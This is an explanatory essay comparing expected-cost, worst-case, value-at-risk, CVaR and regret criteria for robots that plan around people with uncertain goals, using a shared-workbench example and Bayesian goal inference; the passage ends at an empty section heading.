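# Worst-case and average performance as criteria for robots that plan near people

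## A robot, a person and a goal the robot does not know

A robot that works near people has to choose its movements before it knows what they will do. For example, a robot arm and a worker may share a bench, with the arm reaching into the space between them to set down a part while the worker reaches in to drop a finished piece into either a left or a right bin. The arm cannot directly observe which bin the worker intends to use. If it swings across the right half of the bench, the part arrives early without any problem when the worker turns left, but the arm and the worker's forearm reach the same spot at the same moment when the worker turns right.

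An engineer can judge the arm's plan by its average performance over everything the worker might do, or by its performance in the worst case. The two criteria can lead to different plans for the same arm and bench, given the same information about the worker.

In one laboratory trial in *I-Planner* (2016), a robot arm delivered four soda cans to a desk while a person seated there took the cans away, deliberately reaching across the arm's path as it moved fast. A planner that did not predict the person's movements could not replan in time, and the arm either hit the person's arm or jerked. Taking turns would prevent this, but *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) points out that strict turn-taking makes each partner wait through the other's entire pick-and-place action, which is slow. Choosing a compromise between always waiting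 and never waiting requires a way to score plans.

### The basic terms

The *state* describes everything that matters at one moment, which here means the positions of the arm, the worker's hands and the parts. An *action* is what the robot or the person does during one short step of time. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) uses these terms for a drone flying near a worker. The state is the positions of both, the actions are their velocities, and the current state and the two actions determine the next state. A *plan* is the robot's choice of actions for the whole interaction, including any rule for changing them along the way.

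The *cost* is a number that measures how badly the interaction went, both for the robot's task and for the people near it. In Christie and Losey's model, the cost is the sum of a term for each step and a term for the final state, and it depends on the person's actions as well as the robot's. The same flight has a low cost if the worker stops and a very high one if the worker walks into the drone. The designer decides what counts towards the cost and how many seconds of delay weigh as much as a bruise.

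The person's *objective* is what they are trying to achieve, written as a goal ("the left bin") or as their own cost function. The robot cannot see it. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) describes the interaction as a game between two players, each with a reward function (a cost with its sign reversed) that the other may not know in detail. Dragan also stresses that people react to what the robot does, so they are more than moving obstacles. A worker who sees the arm coming may pull back, or may speed up to get there first.

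The robot cannot observe the person's objective, so it holds a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each objective the person might have. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) uses a short list of possible intents, each with a probability. Its examples are a car that cannot tell whether a pedestrian intends to jaywalk and an assistive robot that cannot tell which tool a surgeon will want next. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the list contains the unfinished tasks in a shared workspace. When a task is finished, the robot sets that task's probability to zero and rescales the rest. The robot also updates its belief as the person moves, using a calculation described in a later section.

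A robot could act on its single best guess of the person's goal, a *point estimate*. Peters and colleagues illustrate the risk with a jaywalking pedestrian whom a robot car considers equally likely to go left or right. If the car planned only for "left", it would have a 50 percent chance of being on a collision course.

### One plan, many costs

Suppose the arm's plan is settled. Its cost still isn't one number, and there are two separate reasons for that.

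The robot cannot be sure what a person will do next, for two reasons. It does not know the person's objective, and even a person whose objective is known acts unpredictably. The worker heading for the right bin may go straight there, or hesitate, or fumble the piece and grab for it halfway across the bench. *MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019), a paper on predicting traffic, calls doubt about what someone intends to do *intent uncertainty* and doubt about how they will carry it out *control uncertainty*. Its model gives a probability to each of a fixed set of typical paths, and a bell-shaped spread of positions around each path at every moment.

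They tested the idea on an artificial three-way junction, where simulated travellers took the left, middle and right branches with probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent and wavered along the way. A model with three typical paths recovered both the branch probabilities and the wavering. A model with only one path predicted the mean of all the routes, with uncertainty that grew as the routes spread apart. At the bench, the equivalent mistake would be to average reaches to the left and right bins and predict a hand in the middle, where there is no bin. *NavWM* (2026), a planner for robot navigation, still separates the target from small variations in the movement towards it.

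The main reason to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty is that they behave differently over time. Watching the worker's hand for another half second may show which bin it is heading for, but it won't show whether the worker is about to drop the piece. Researchers can at least record people at work beforehand to measure how much their movements vary. *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning for Predicting Human Reaching* (2016) describes recording 16 people as they carried out a set task while a robot moved through the same workspace on fixed paths. The 15 usable recordings yielded a library of 2,120 reaching motions. Such a library shows how people usually reach, but it provides much less information about a movement that someone makes once in ten thousand tries.

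Together, these give each plan a list of possible costs and a probability for each. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) calls this a *cost distribution*. To compare two plans, a planner has to compare their distributions, and most planners do so by reducing each distribution to a single number.

### The average and two worst cases

Write $p$ for the robot's plan, $\theta$ for the person's objective, $b(\theta)$ for the probability that the robot's belief gives to that objective, and $a$ for everything the person does during the interaction. $J(p,a)$ is the resulting cost. For one fixed objective, the person's unpredictability averages out to

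$$C(p,\theta)=\sum_{a} P(a\mid\theta,p)\,J(p,a),$$

where $P(a\mid\theta,p)$ is the probability that someone with objective $\theta$, faced with plan $p$, behaves in the way $a$. (For continuous movements the sum becomes an integral.)

The *expected cost*, or mean cost, weights each objective by the belief:

$$E(p)=\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,C(p,\theta).$$

The *worst case over objectives* ignores how likely each objective is and takes the one for which the plan does worst:

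$$W_{\text{obj}}(p)=\max_{\theta}\,C(p,\theta).$$

The *worst case over actions* ignores objectives altogether and takes the most damaging thing the person could do:

$$W_{\text{act}}(p)=\max_{a}\,J(p,a).$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so $E(p)\le W_{\text{obj}}(p)\le W_{\text{act}}(p)$, as long as the last maximum covers everything the person might actually do. $W_{\text{obj}}$ still averages over the person's actions for each goal, so a plan can score well for both the left bin and the right bin even if it causes a rare collision when the worker fumbles on the way to one of them. A claim that a robot is "safe in the worst case" therefore means little unless the claimant specifies what the maximum ranges over.

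Published planners differ on this. Christie and Losey take the worst case over the person's actions. They treat the person as an opponent who sees the robot's plan and responds with whatever action raises the cost most, within bounds that the designer sets. They do not account for which bin the person wants. Peters and colleagues combine the two criteria. They minimise expected cost over the person's possible objectives, but add constraints, such as avoiding a collision, that the plan must satisfy for every intent on the list. They assume that the person acts rationally on each intent, so their model leaves out fumbles.

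*Minimax planning* means choosing the plan whose highest possible cost is lowest. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of a textbook on planning, gives a small example in which this can lead to a different choice from minimising expected cost. A robot has three actions, and the world can respond in three ways. The minimax choice is the first action, which can never cost more than 1. If the three responses have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the second action has the lowest expected cost, at −1 (a negative cost is a gain). If the probabilities are instead 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, the first action also has the lowest expected cost. The minimax choice is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the probabilities.

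That makes the average the better-informed criterion when the probabilities are sound, but a doubtful one when somebody made them up. LaValle warns in particular against assigning equal probabilities to every possibility for lack of data and then trusting the result. A robot that starts the shift with even odds on the two bins may be relying on good records or on none, and the formula for $E(p)$ is the same in both cases.

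### Where the choice came from

The choice between these criteria is older than most research on robots working beside people. LaValle and Hutchinson (1998), in *An Objective-Based Framework for Motion Planning under Sensing and Control Uncertainties*, dealt with robots that steer and sense their own position imprecisely, as when a robot arm tries to push a peg into a hole. Most earlier planners for such tasks searched for a plan guaranteed to reach the goal as long as the errors stayed within fixed bounds. A smaller line of work assigned probabilities to the errors. Researchers often used quite different methods for these two models of error.

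LaValle and Hutchinson brought the worst-case and average criteria together by adding an imaginary second player, called nature, that picks the error at every step. If the planner has only the range of possible errors, it treats nature as an opponent and minimises the greatest possible loss. If it has the probability of each error, it minimises the expected loss. The rest of the method, including the step-by-step calculation backwards from the goal, is much the same for both.

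The choice of criterion made a large difference in LaValle and Hutchinson's computed examples. The workspace was 100 units across, and the robot's loss increased with the distance it travelled, with a further 10,000 added if it failed to finish at the goal. Under the average, a 1 percent chance of failure adds about 100 to the loss, which might be acceptable to avoid a long detour. Under the worst case, any possible failure adds the full 10,000, however unlikely. When the robot's sensing was imperfect, the worst-case planner found no solution with the same errors for which the averaging planner had found one. LaValle and Hutchinson got a worst-case solution only after assuming smaller errors, including half the error in sensed position.

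So a worst-case criterion can require more than any plan can achieve. Its guarantee also depends on the assumed bounds on error. LaValle and Hutchinson say that if the real errors can exceed those bounds, the planner has guaranteed nothing. They thought wrong probabilities had less drastic consequences.

In this framework, nature means friction and sensor noise. A person, unlike noise, has a goal, which makes their behaviour more predictable. But people also react to the robot and occasionally do something no designer thought to include in the model. The mathematics extends easily to a robot working beside a person, but it is much less clear that an opponent or a random process is a good model of that person. Researchers have since put considerable work into finding a better one.

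The two criteria have changed little. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) places them at opposite ends of a scale of risk aversion, with expected cost as indifference to risk and the worst case as extreme aversion. It warns that keeping the average and raising the penalty for collisions until the robot behaves acceptably quickly becomes "cost function hacking" and, done carelessly, can make a robot behave irrationally. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, still teaches students the worst-case and mean-cost formulas side by side as different criteria. The average remains the default. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) bases its treatment of decisions under uncertainty on expected cost, which it calls the most common formulation in the literature, and mentions worst-case performance only in a footnote. Other measures fall between the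 two or outside that scale, such as conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of outcomes, and regret, which compares a plan with the best one available in hindsight.

### Why factories and operating rooms make the choice matter

LaValle's textbook describes expected cost as the average over many independent trials, assuming the world keeps behaving as it did when the statistics were gathered. A manufacturer whose robot repeats the same cycle thousands of times a day gets something close to that average, but the worker at the bench does not. If a plan saves two seconds on every cycle but very rarely crushes a hand, the factory gains the time and one person permanently loses the use of a hand.

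Surgery is a starker case because a patient usually has only one operation, so good and bad outcomes cannot even out over repeated operations. Suppose a robot assisting a surgeon misjudges which instrument the surgeon wants and gets in the way at the wrong moment. The result may be a short delay or a damaged nerve. LaValle and Hutchinson's remark that a guarantee is most useful when the penalty for failure is severe applies here.

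Robots near people need not always plan for the worst case. Most of what goes wrong at a shared workbench is minor, such as a second's wait or a part put down twice, and average performance is a good measure when losses are small, frequent and easy to correct. An arm that plans against everything a worker could conceivably do may never enter the shared space while the worker is in reach, which would make it of little use. In an operating room, holding back can also be dangerous, because a surgeon trying to stop a bleed needs the clamp immediately.

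## How an average can hide a large loss

In the earlier example of the arm and the worker at a shared bench, let the left bin be A and the right bin be B. The robot assigns probability 0.95 to the worker reaching for A next and 0.05 to the worker reaching for B. It can choose between two plans. The *fast plan* swings the part straight across the right half of the bench. The loss is 10 if the worker reaches for A, but 100 if the worker reaches for B, because the arm then hits the worker's forearm. The *cautious plan* carries the part around the shared space, which takes longer and gives a loss of 15 whichever bin the worker wants. These numbers are illustrative, since no factory would accept a collision in one cycle out of twenty. The worker is assumed to reach for a given bin in the same way every time, so the only uncertainty is about the worker's objective.

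The mean cost of the fast plan is

$$0.95\times 10+0.05\times 100=14.5,$$

against 15 for the cautious plan, so a planner that minimises expected cost picks the fast plan. A minimax planner compares worst cases of 100 and 15 and picks the cautious one.

Over 100 typical cycles, the fast plan saves 5 on each of 95 cycles, or 475 in all, and loses 85 on each of the other five, or 425 in all. The average shows only the difference, which is half a point per cycle in favour of the fast plan. A plan that cost exactly 14.5 every time would have the same mean and would never hit anyone. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) makes the general point, for underwater robots, that the mean is a poor guide to rare bad outcomes when the robot's belief is lopsided or has several separate peaks. The point applies here because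 a belief about two bins has two peaks.

### Measuring the tail

One alternative to the mean is a *quantile*, the cost that a given share of outcomes do not exceed. Write $Z$ for the uncertain cost of a plan. Its *value at risk* at level $\alpha$ is the lowest cost that the plan exceeds with probability no greater than $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z>z)\le\alpha\}.$$

The fast plan's cost exceeds 10 with a probability of exactly 0.05, so its value at risk at the 5 percent level is 10. The cautious plan's is 15, so the fast plan has a larger advantage by this measure than by the mean. At the 4 percent level, however, the fast plan's value at risk is 100. Value at risk depends on where the tail begins, not on how large the costs are beyond that point. If a collision had a cost of 10,000 instead of 100, the fast plan's mean would rise to 509.5, but its value at risk at the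 5 percent level would still be 10.

A *chance constraint* can also hide a large loss. It limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold, for example by requiring that no more than 5 percent of cycles cost more than 50. The fast plan meets that limit whether a collision costs 100 or 10,000, and would fail a 1 percent limit in either case. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* treats chance constraints as suitable for yes-or-no events, such as whether a collision happens, and unsuitable when outcomes vary in severity. At the bench, a limit on the probability of contact would treat a brushed sleeve the same as a crushed hand.

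*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, write it as an average of quantiles across the tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\gamma(Z)\,d\gamma.$$

The worst 5 percent of the fast plan's outcomes are all collisions, so its CVaR at that level is 100. Half of the worst 10 percent are collisions, which gives an average of 55. For any level $\alpha$ of 5 percent or more, its CVaR is $10+4.5/\alpha$, which falls to the ordinary mean of 14.5 when $\alpha=1$. The fast plan's CVaR is lower than the cautious plan's 15 only when the planner averages over more than the worst 90 percent of outcomes.

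A common shortcut for computing CVaR is to take the mean of all costs at or above the value at risk. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) restrict that formula to continuous distributions in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. The bench example shows why. The fast plan's value at risk at 5 percent is 10, and every outcome costs at least 10, so the shortcut returns the plain mean, 14.5.

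CVaR leaves out outcomes outside the chosen worst share, so it cannot separate two plans that differ only in how well they do on ordinary days. Because it is still an average, it can also hide a loss much rarer than its level. Suppose the cautious plan had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a loss of 10,000. Its CVaR at 5 percent would be about 35, still far below the fast plan's 100. Even so, a limit on CVaR is stricter than the matching chance constraint because, as Han and colleagues note, any plan that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint. A plan can meet the chance constraint and still fail the CVaR limit. With a limit of 50 at the 10 percent level, the fast plan meets the chance constraint because its loss exceeds 50 in fewer than 10 percent of cases, but it fails the CVaR limit because its CVaR is 55.

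*Regret* compares a plan with the best plan for the objective the person turned out to have:

$$R(p,\theta)=C(p,\theta)-\min_{p'}C(p',\theta).$$

If the worker reaches for A, the fast plan has no regret and the cautious plan has a regret of 5. If the worker reaches for B, the fast plan has a regret of 85 and the cautious plan has none. Averaged over the belief, the regrets are 4.25 and 4.75. This is the same half-point gap as before, because the best achievable cost for each bin does not depend on the robot's plan. Regret changes the decision only when the planner compares the plans by their largest regret, which is 85 for the fast plan and 5 for the cautious one.

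| Measure | Fast plan | Cautious plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cost | 14.5 | 15 |
| Worst case over objectives | 100 | 15 |
| Value at risk, 5 percent | 10 | 15 |
| CVaR, 5 percent | 100 | 15 |
| CVaR, 10 percent | 55 | 15 |
| Probability of a cost above 50 | 5 percent | 0 |
| Largest regret | 85 | 5 |

### Which measures are reasonable

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* tries to narrow the choice by listing properties that any sensible measure should have. It imagines a government agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money in advance to cover whatever costs the robot may run up. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk, and it should obey six axioms:

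- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that charge.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
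- Law invariance: only the costs and their probabilities matter, whichever events produce them.

Some popular measures can rank a worse controller above a better one. One is the mean loss plus a multiple of the variance, which engineers often use to penalise unpredictability. In the paper's example, one controller has a loss of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a loss of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four circumstances. The second never does better than the first, but its loss varies less, so its mean plus variance is lower, at about 3.44 compared with 3.75.

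Adding a second bench shows that value at risk violates subadditivity. If two independent arms both use the fast plan, each has a value at risk of 10 at the 5 percent level. The chance that at least one of them hits somebody is 9.75 percent, so their combined value at risk is 110. An agency that set deposits this way would collect 20 for the two robots separately but need 110 for them together.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR all satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms rule out some bad measures but do not settle whether a robot should minimise its average cost or its worst one. Any measure that satisfies all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so the remaining choice is how to weight those levels. The deposit makes sense only if costs are in money. That starting assumption is more contentious near people, because someone must first put a price on harm such as an injured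 hand.

### The argument for the average

Someone who favours expected cost can reply that the bench example doesn't count against it. The 100 assigned to a collision should reflect how bad a collision is compared with a few seconds' delay. If 100 is right, the mean already counts the collision in full, and giving it extra weight through the worst case or CVaR counts it twice. If 100 is too low, the designer should correct it to reflect how bad a collision is, rather than raise it until the robot's behaviour looks acceptable.

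The worst-case rule also has a serious problem, which Harsanyi (1975) described in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule to derive principles of justice. When outcomes are gains instead of losses, the rule is called *maximin*, and it selects the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is, and it would likewise forbid anyone from ever crossing a street.

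The same thing happens at the bench if the probability of a reach for bin B falls from 5 percent to one in a million. The worst cases are still 100 and 15, so a minimax planner still chooses the cautious plan. Over a million cycles, that plan adds about 5 million in delay to avoid one collision that would have added 85. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argues that this happens only where maximising expected utility (the counterpart of minimising expected cost) would do about as well.

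This is a convincing objection to using the worst case as the only criterion. It is much weaker against CVaR, which depends on probabilities. If the chance of B is one in a million, the fast plan's CVaR at 5 percent is about 10.002, and a planner using CVaR would choose the fast plan.

### Doubtful prices and probabilities

Defending the mean requires the right collision penalty and the right probability, and at the bench neither has much room for error. The fast plan has the lower mean only while the penalty is below 110 and the probability of B is below 1 in 18, or about 5.6 percent. An engineer who watched 100 reaches and saw five go to bin B would estimate the probability at 5 percent, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 5 percent from 5.6. It is also hard to see how anyone could justify a penalty of 100 over one of 115.

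Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, set out the two rules that LaValle and Hutchinson later used for robots, and considered the minimax rule reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. Under general conditions, the minimax choice is also the best choice on average for some least favourable set of probabilities. The cautious plan has the lower mean whenever the probability of B is above 1 in 18, so a robot that picks it on worst-case grounds behaves as if B were at least that likely. This is a small distortion if the robot believes the probability is 5 percent, but an enormous one if it believes the probability is one in a million.

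Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) defends a worst-case rule on similar grounds, although the book is a classic statement of the view that rational people act on personal probabilities. Savage's minimax rule minimises the largest regret, which the book calls loss. Savage imagines an adviser who recommends a different act based on long experience, and replies that the adviser may well be right, but the minimax act can lose at most a known, tolerable amount, and the adviser can't say the same of the alternative. Savage would give this answer even if a personal estimate favoured the adviser's act, as long as that estimate was too vague to trust. The argument works best when the guaranteed maximum is small compared with what the alternatives could lose, as it is for the bench, where the largest regrets are 5 and 85.

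CVaR offers more adjustable protection against wrong probabilities. Singh and colleagues use a theorem that every measure satisfying the first four axioms equals the highest mean cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than $1/\alpha$. At the 10 percent level, the set therefore allows a reach for B to be up to ten times as likely as the robot believes. Raising its probability from 5 to 50 percent gives the fast plan a mean cost of 55, which is its CVaR. A designer who trusts the robot's belief more can choose a higher level.

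Designers can try to learn how heavily a robot should weigh different outcomes by asking people which of two robot behaviours they prefer, but most methods for doing so assume that people weigh risks by expected utility, and often they don't. Singh and colleagues had ten people follow an erratic car in a driving simulator and found that their driving styles ranged from risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. A model that allowed for risk aversion predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral one, especially when a collision was possible.

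In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation how a learner's assumptions about users' attitudes to risk affect the reward function it learns. A robot moved among simulated pedestrians, and synthetic users compared pairs of its actions, each with 50 possible outcomes. Some users were risk-neutral and judged actions by expected utility. Others were risk-sensitive and followed *cumulative prospect theory*, a psychological model in which people give rare events too much weight and feel losses more strongly than gains. A learner that assumed expected utility did best with the risk-neutral users. With the risk-sensitive users, it recovered a worse reward function, and its choices in new scenes had higher regret than those of a learner built on prospect theory. A likely explanation is that it mistook users' fear of a rare collision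 for evidence of how bad collisions are.

These results are preliminary, and the study had no human participants. The synthetic users followed the same kind of model that the better learner assumed, which gave that learner an advantage it might not have with real people. Still, the simulations show how penalties learned from people could be systematically wrong, and a robot that used them to minimise its expected penalty would carry the error into every plan.

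The other objection to the mean is that the person who gets hurt does not receive the average gain, and better estimates would not change that. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* discusses Rawls's version of this objection, that utilitarianism blurs the distinction between persons by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Weithman argues that modifying utilitarianism to give extra weight to those who do worst does not answer the objection, because the modified theory rests on untenable assumptions. CVaR is open to a similar objection because, although it gives more weight to bad outcomes, the cost it averages still combines the factory's time with the worker's injuries.

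A separate limit on injuries addresses this objection better. Wald noted that limiting the probability of certain errors may be desirable when errors are of completely different kinds, such as one that kills people and one that loses money. Such a limit is effectively a chance constraint. The factory can then choose the plan with the lowest average delay among those that keep the worker's risk of injury below the limit. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and like any other chance constraint, it doesn't account for how severe an injury would be.

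### When every plan has a bad outcome

Worst-case cost can also fail to separate two plans when some event is equally bad under both, however likely that event is. Suppose the worker might trip and fall across the bench, at a cost of 120 under either plan. The worst case is now 120 for both, so minimax gives no reason to prefer the cautious plan, although the fast one still hits the worker on every reach for B. Comparing the plans by regret avoids this problem. No plan does better than 120 in a fall, so the regret there is zero for both plans, and the largest regrets are still 85 and 5.

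For the same reason Savage considered regret the only defensible quantity for a worst-case rule. One of the book's examples, which comes from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, shows how badly the raw cost can behave. A person watches $n$ tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, $q$, is unknown. The person then names a number $\hat q$ between 0 and 1 as a forecast for the next toss, and pays a fine of $(1-\hat q)^2$ if it lands heads or $\hat q^2$ if it lands tails. The expected fine is

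$$(\hat q-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and it is largest for a fair coin. To minimise the highest expected fine, a forecaster should therefore always answer one half, even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret leaves out that term, so only $(\hat q-q)^2$ remains. The forecast that minimises the highest expected regret does use the tosses, and after 100 of them its expected regret is about 0.002, against as much as 0.25 for always answering one half. A robot that watches a worker's hand before choosing a plan could have the same problem, since a rule based on worst-case loss may give it no reason to use what it sees.

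In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) compared the two rules for software agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Training that concentrates on the partner with the lowest score can settle on one with whom every strategy fails, so the agent learns nothing. Training on regret does not concentrate on such a partner, because it produces no regret.

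The first test used three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or exploits the other (defects), with nine kinds of training partner. The agent trained to maximize its worst score was guaranteed at least 3.00 points, but its regret reached 9.00 because it had prepared for a partner who always defects and responded poorly to one who cooperated. The agent trained to minimize regret could score as low as 2.26, but its largest regret was only 3.79. The agent trained to maximize its average score over partners had the highest average, 8.54, with a lowest score of 2.00 and a largest regret of 4.97.

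Training on regret worked less well in a harder task, a simulated kitchen where two cooks deliver soup together. In a set of standard test scenarios, the agent trained on its worst score had a higher average score than the agent trained on regret, and its largest regret was lower (118 against 187). Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible response to every partner, which takes a lot of computation in a complicated task, so Villin and colleagues had to estimate it. They point out that worst-case score is a safe enough objective if no partner in training can make every strategy equally bad. They also prefer it where results must not fall below some threshold, as with casualties in surgery.

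Minimising the largest regret has another odd property, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff. The choice between two plans can depend on a third that nobody would use. Suppose an arm can take a high route, with a loss of 16 if the worker wants bin A and 12 if the worker wants bin B, or a low route, with losses of 10 and 20. The largest regret is 6 for the high route and 8 for the low one, so the arm should take the high route. Now an engineer adds a shortcut with losses of 5 for A and 40 for B. Its largest regret is 28, which rules it out. But the shortcut lowers the smallest possible loss for A from 10 to 5, which raises the high route's largest regret to 11. The low route's largest regret is still 8, so the arm should now take the low route.

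Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has goose and therefore buys duck instead of chicken. Savage concluded that the rule could not be said to find the best act and was at most a useful rule of thumb when probabilities were too vague to act on. Savage had lost even that confidence by the 1972 edition, whose new preface lists minimax rules among the ill-founded methods of statistics. The problem matters in practice for robots that generate candidate plans at random, because their choice may depend on which bad candidates happened to come up.

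## How a robot infers a person's objective, and what that does to the worst outcomes

The fast plan and the cautious plan both commit the arm before the worker has moved. But a hand usually starts to drift towards one bin well before reaching it, and a robot with a camera can use that drift to decide which plan to follow. In *objective inference*, the robot uses such movements to calculate an updated belief about what the person wants.

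### From a movement to a belief

The robot starts with a list of candidate objectives. At the bench, the candidates are the two bins. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), they are the locations of the unfinished tasks in a shared space. An objective can also be a continuous quantity, such as a driver's preferred speed, in which case the robot's belief is a probability curve over the possible values.

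Next, the robot needs to know how likely each movement is under each objective. People don't always move efficiently, so the usual assumption is that they mostly choose actions that cost them little, and that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. This is the *Boltzmann model*, which borrows its formula from physics:

$$P(u\mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{-\beta Q_\theta(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{-\beta Q_\theta(x,u')}}.$$

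Here $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the person's next action, and $Q_\theta(x,u)$ is the total cost, under objective $\theta$, of taking that action and then continuing as well as possible. The parameter $\beta$ describes how consistently the person chooses low-cost actions. At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always takes the lowest-cost one. Liu and colleagues base the cost on the distance to the goal, so steps towards the goal are more probable than steps away from it.

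The probability of each action depends only on differences in cost. Suppose $\beta=1$ and, for a worker who wants the left bin, the cost of starting to the right is 2.2 higher than the cost of starting to the left. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, the worker starts to the left nine times out of ten. With $\beta=2$, that rises to about 99 times out of 100. The designer has to estimate $\beta$ from data or guess it, and its value can be interpreted only if the units of the cost are known.

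*Bayes' rule* then combines these probabilities with the belief the robot already had:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\frac{P(u\mid x,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(u\mid x,\theta')\,b(\theta')}.$$

The robot at the bench initially assigns a probability of 95 percent to bin A (left) and 5 percent to bin B (right). If the worker's hand first moves right, multiplying the likelihood of that movement by the prior for each bin gives $0.1\times0.95=0.095$ for A and $0.9\times0.05=0.045$ for B, so the probability of B rises to about 32 percent. If the hand first moves left, the probability of B falls to about 0.6 percent.

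Finally, the robot plans with the new belief, carries out the first part of the plan, looks again and repeats the calculation. This replanning makes up for some of the model's faults. Liu and colleagues' robot planned as if the person would follow the best joint plan after reaching the current goal. People often didn't, but the robot recalculated whenever they deviated. Replanning helps only while there is still time to change course. An arm already swinging quickly across the bench may not be able to stop in time when the worker's hand turns right.

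### A reading that is right 90 percent of the time

Now suppose the robot gets one reading of the worker's motion before choosing a plan, and the reading is correct 90 percent of the time, whichever bin the worker is reaching for. Earlier, the worker always reached for a given bin in the same way, but now the start of the reach varies and is sometimes misleading. The robot uses the fast plan after an A reading and the cautious plan after a B reading, which gives four possible outcomes.

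| Bin the worker wants | Reading | Plan | Probability | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | Fast | 85.5 percent | 10 |
| A | B | Cautious | 9.5 percent | 15 |
| B | B | Cautious | 4.5 percent | 15 |
| B | A | Fast | 0.5 percent | 100 |

The mean cost is 11.15, compared with 14.5 for always using the fast plan and 15 for always using the cautious one. Compared with the fast plan, the robot avoids a collision in 4.5 percent of cycles, which lowers the mean cost by 3.825, and loses time to needless caution in 9.5 percent, which raises it by 0.475.

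Inference cuts the chance of the 100 loss from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes (the CVaR at that level) falls from 100 to 23.5, because most of those outcomes are now cautious deliveries with a loss of 15. But the maximum is still 100, because an arm that misreads the worker hits the forearm just as hard as one that makes no inference. The average of the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes is also still 100.

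The same trend continues as the reading becomes more accurate. At 99 percent accuracy, the mean is 10.34 and the chance of a collision is 0.05 percent, but the maximum is still 100. The maximum drops to 15 only if the reading is never wrong.

The two kinds of worst case now differ. The worst case over objectives is 23.5, the average over clear and misleading starts for a worker who wants bin B. The worst case over actions is 100. A minimax planner would still choose the cautious plan under either definition, because that plan's worst case is at most 15.

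This comparison also depends on what the robot would have done without the reading. Suppose the collision penalty is 120 instead of 100. Without a reading, the fast plan has a mean cost of 15.5, so even a robot that minimises expected cost always takes the cautious plan and never hits anyone. With the reading, it takes the fast plan after every A reading, because that plan's expected cost is then low enough, and collisions rise from zero to 0.5 percent of cycles. The same happens for any penalty between 110 and 870. This may be a sensible trade on average, but adding inference to a cautious robot does not necessarily make it safer.

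### One guess or the whole belief

The robot in this example used its whole belief. After a B reading, the probability of B was 32 percent, which gave the fast plan an expected cost of about 39. The robot took the cautious plan because its expected cost was only 15.

A robot can instead plan for the single most probable objective, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. At the bench, A is still the more probable bin even after a B reading, at 68 percent. The robot would therefore use the fast plan after either reading and still hit the worker in 5 percent of cycles.

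Another common point estimate is the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the objective that makes the observed movement most probable, regardless of how common that objective is. This would work well at the bench, because the robot would treat each reading as correct and make the same choices as it would using the full belief. But it fails when a movement fits several objectives about equally well. Before the worker's hand has moved, both bins fit what the robot has seen equally well, so the estimate is arbitrary, even though the robot has records showing that 95 percent of reaches go to A.

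A point estimate can happen to lead to a good decision, but it doesn't include the uncertainty that the planner needs to consider. Keeping the whole belief preserves that uncertainty but doesn't change the criterion. The robot with a mean cost of 11.15 is still minimising expected cost, and it accepts the remaining 0.5 percent chance of a collision because doing so lowers the average cost.

### When each side reacts to the other

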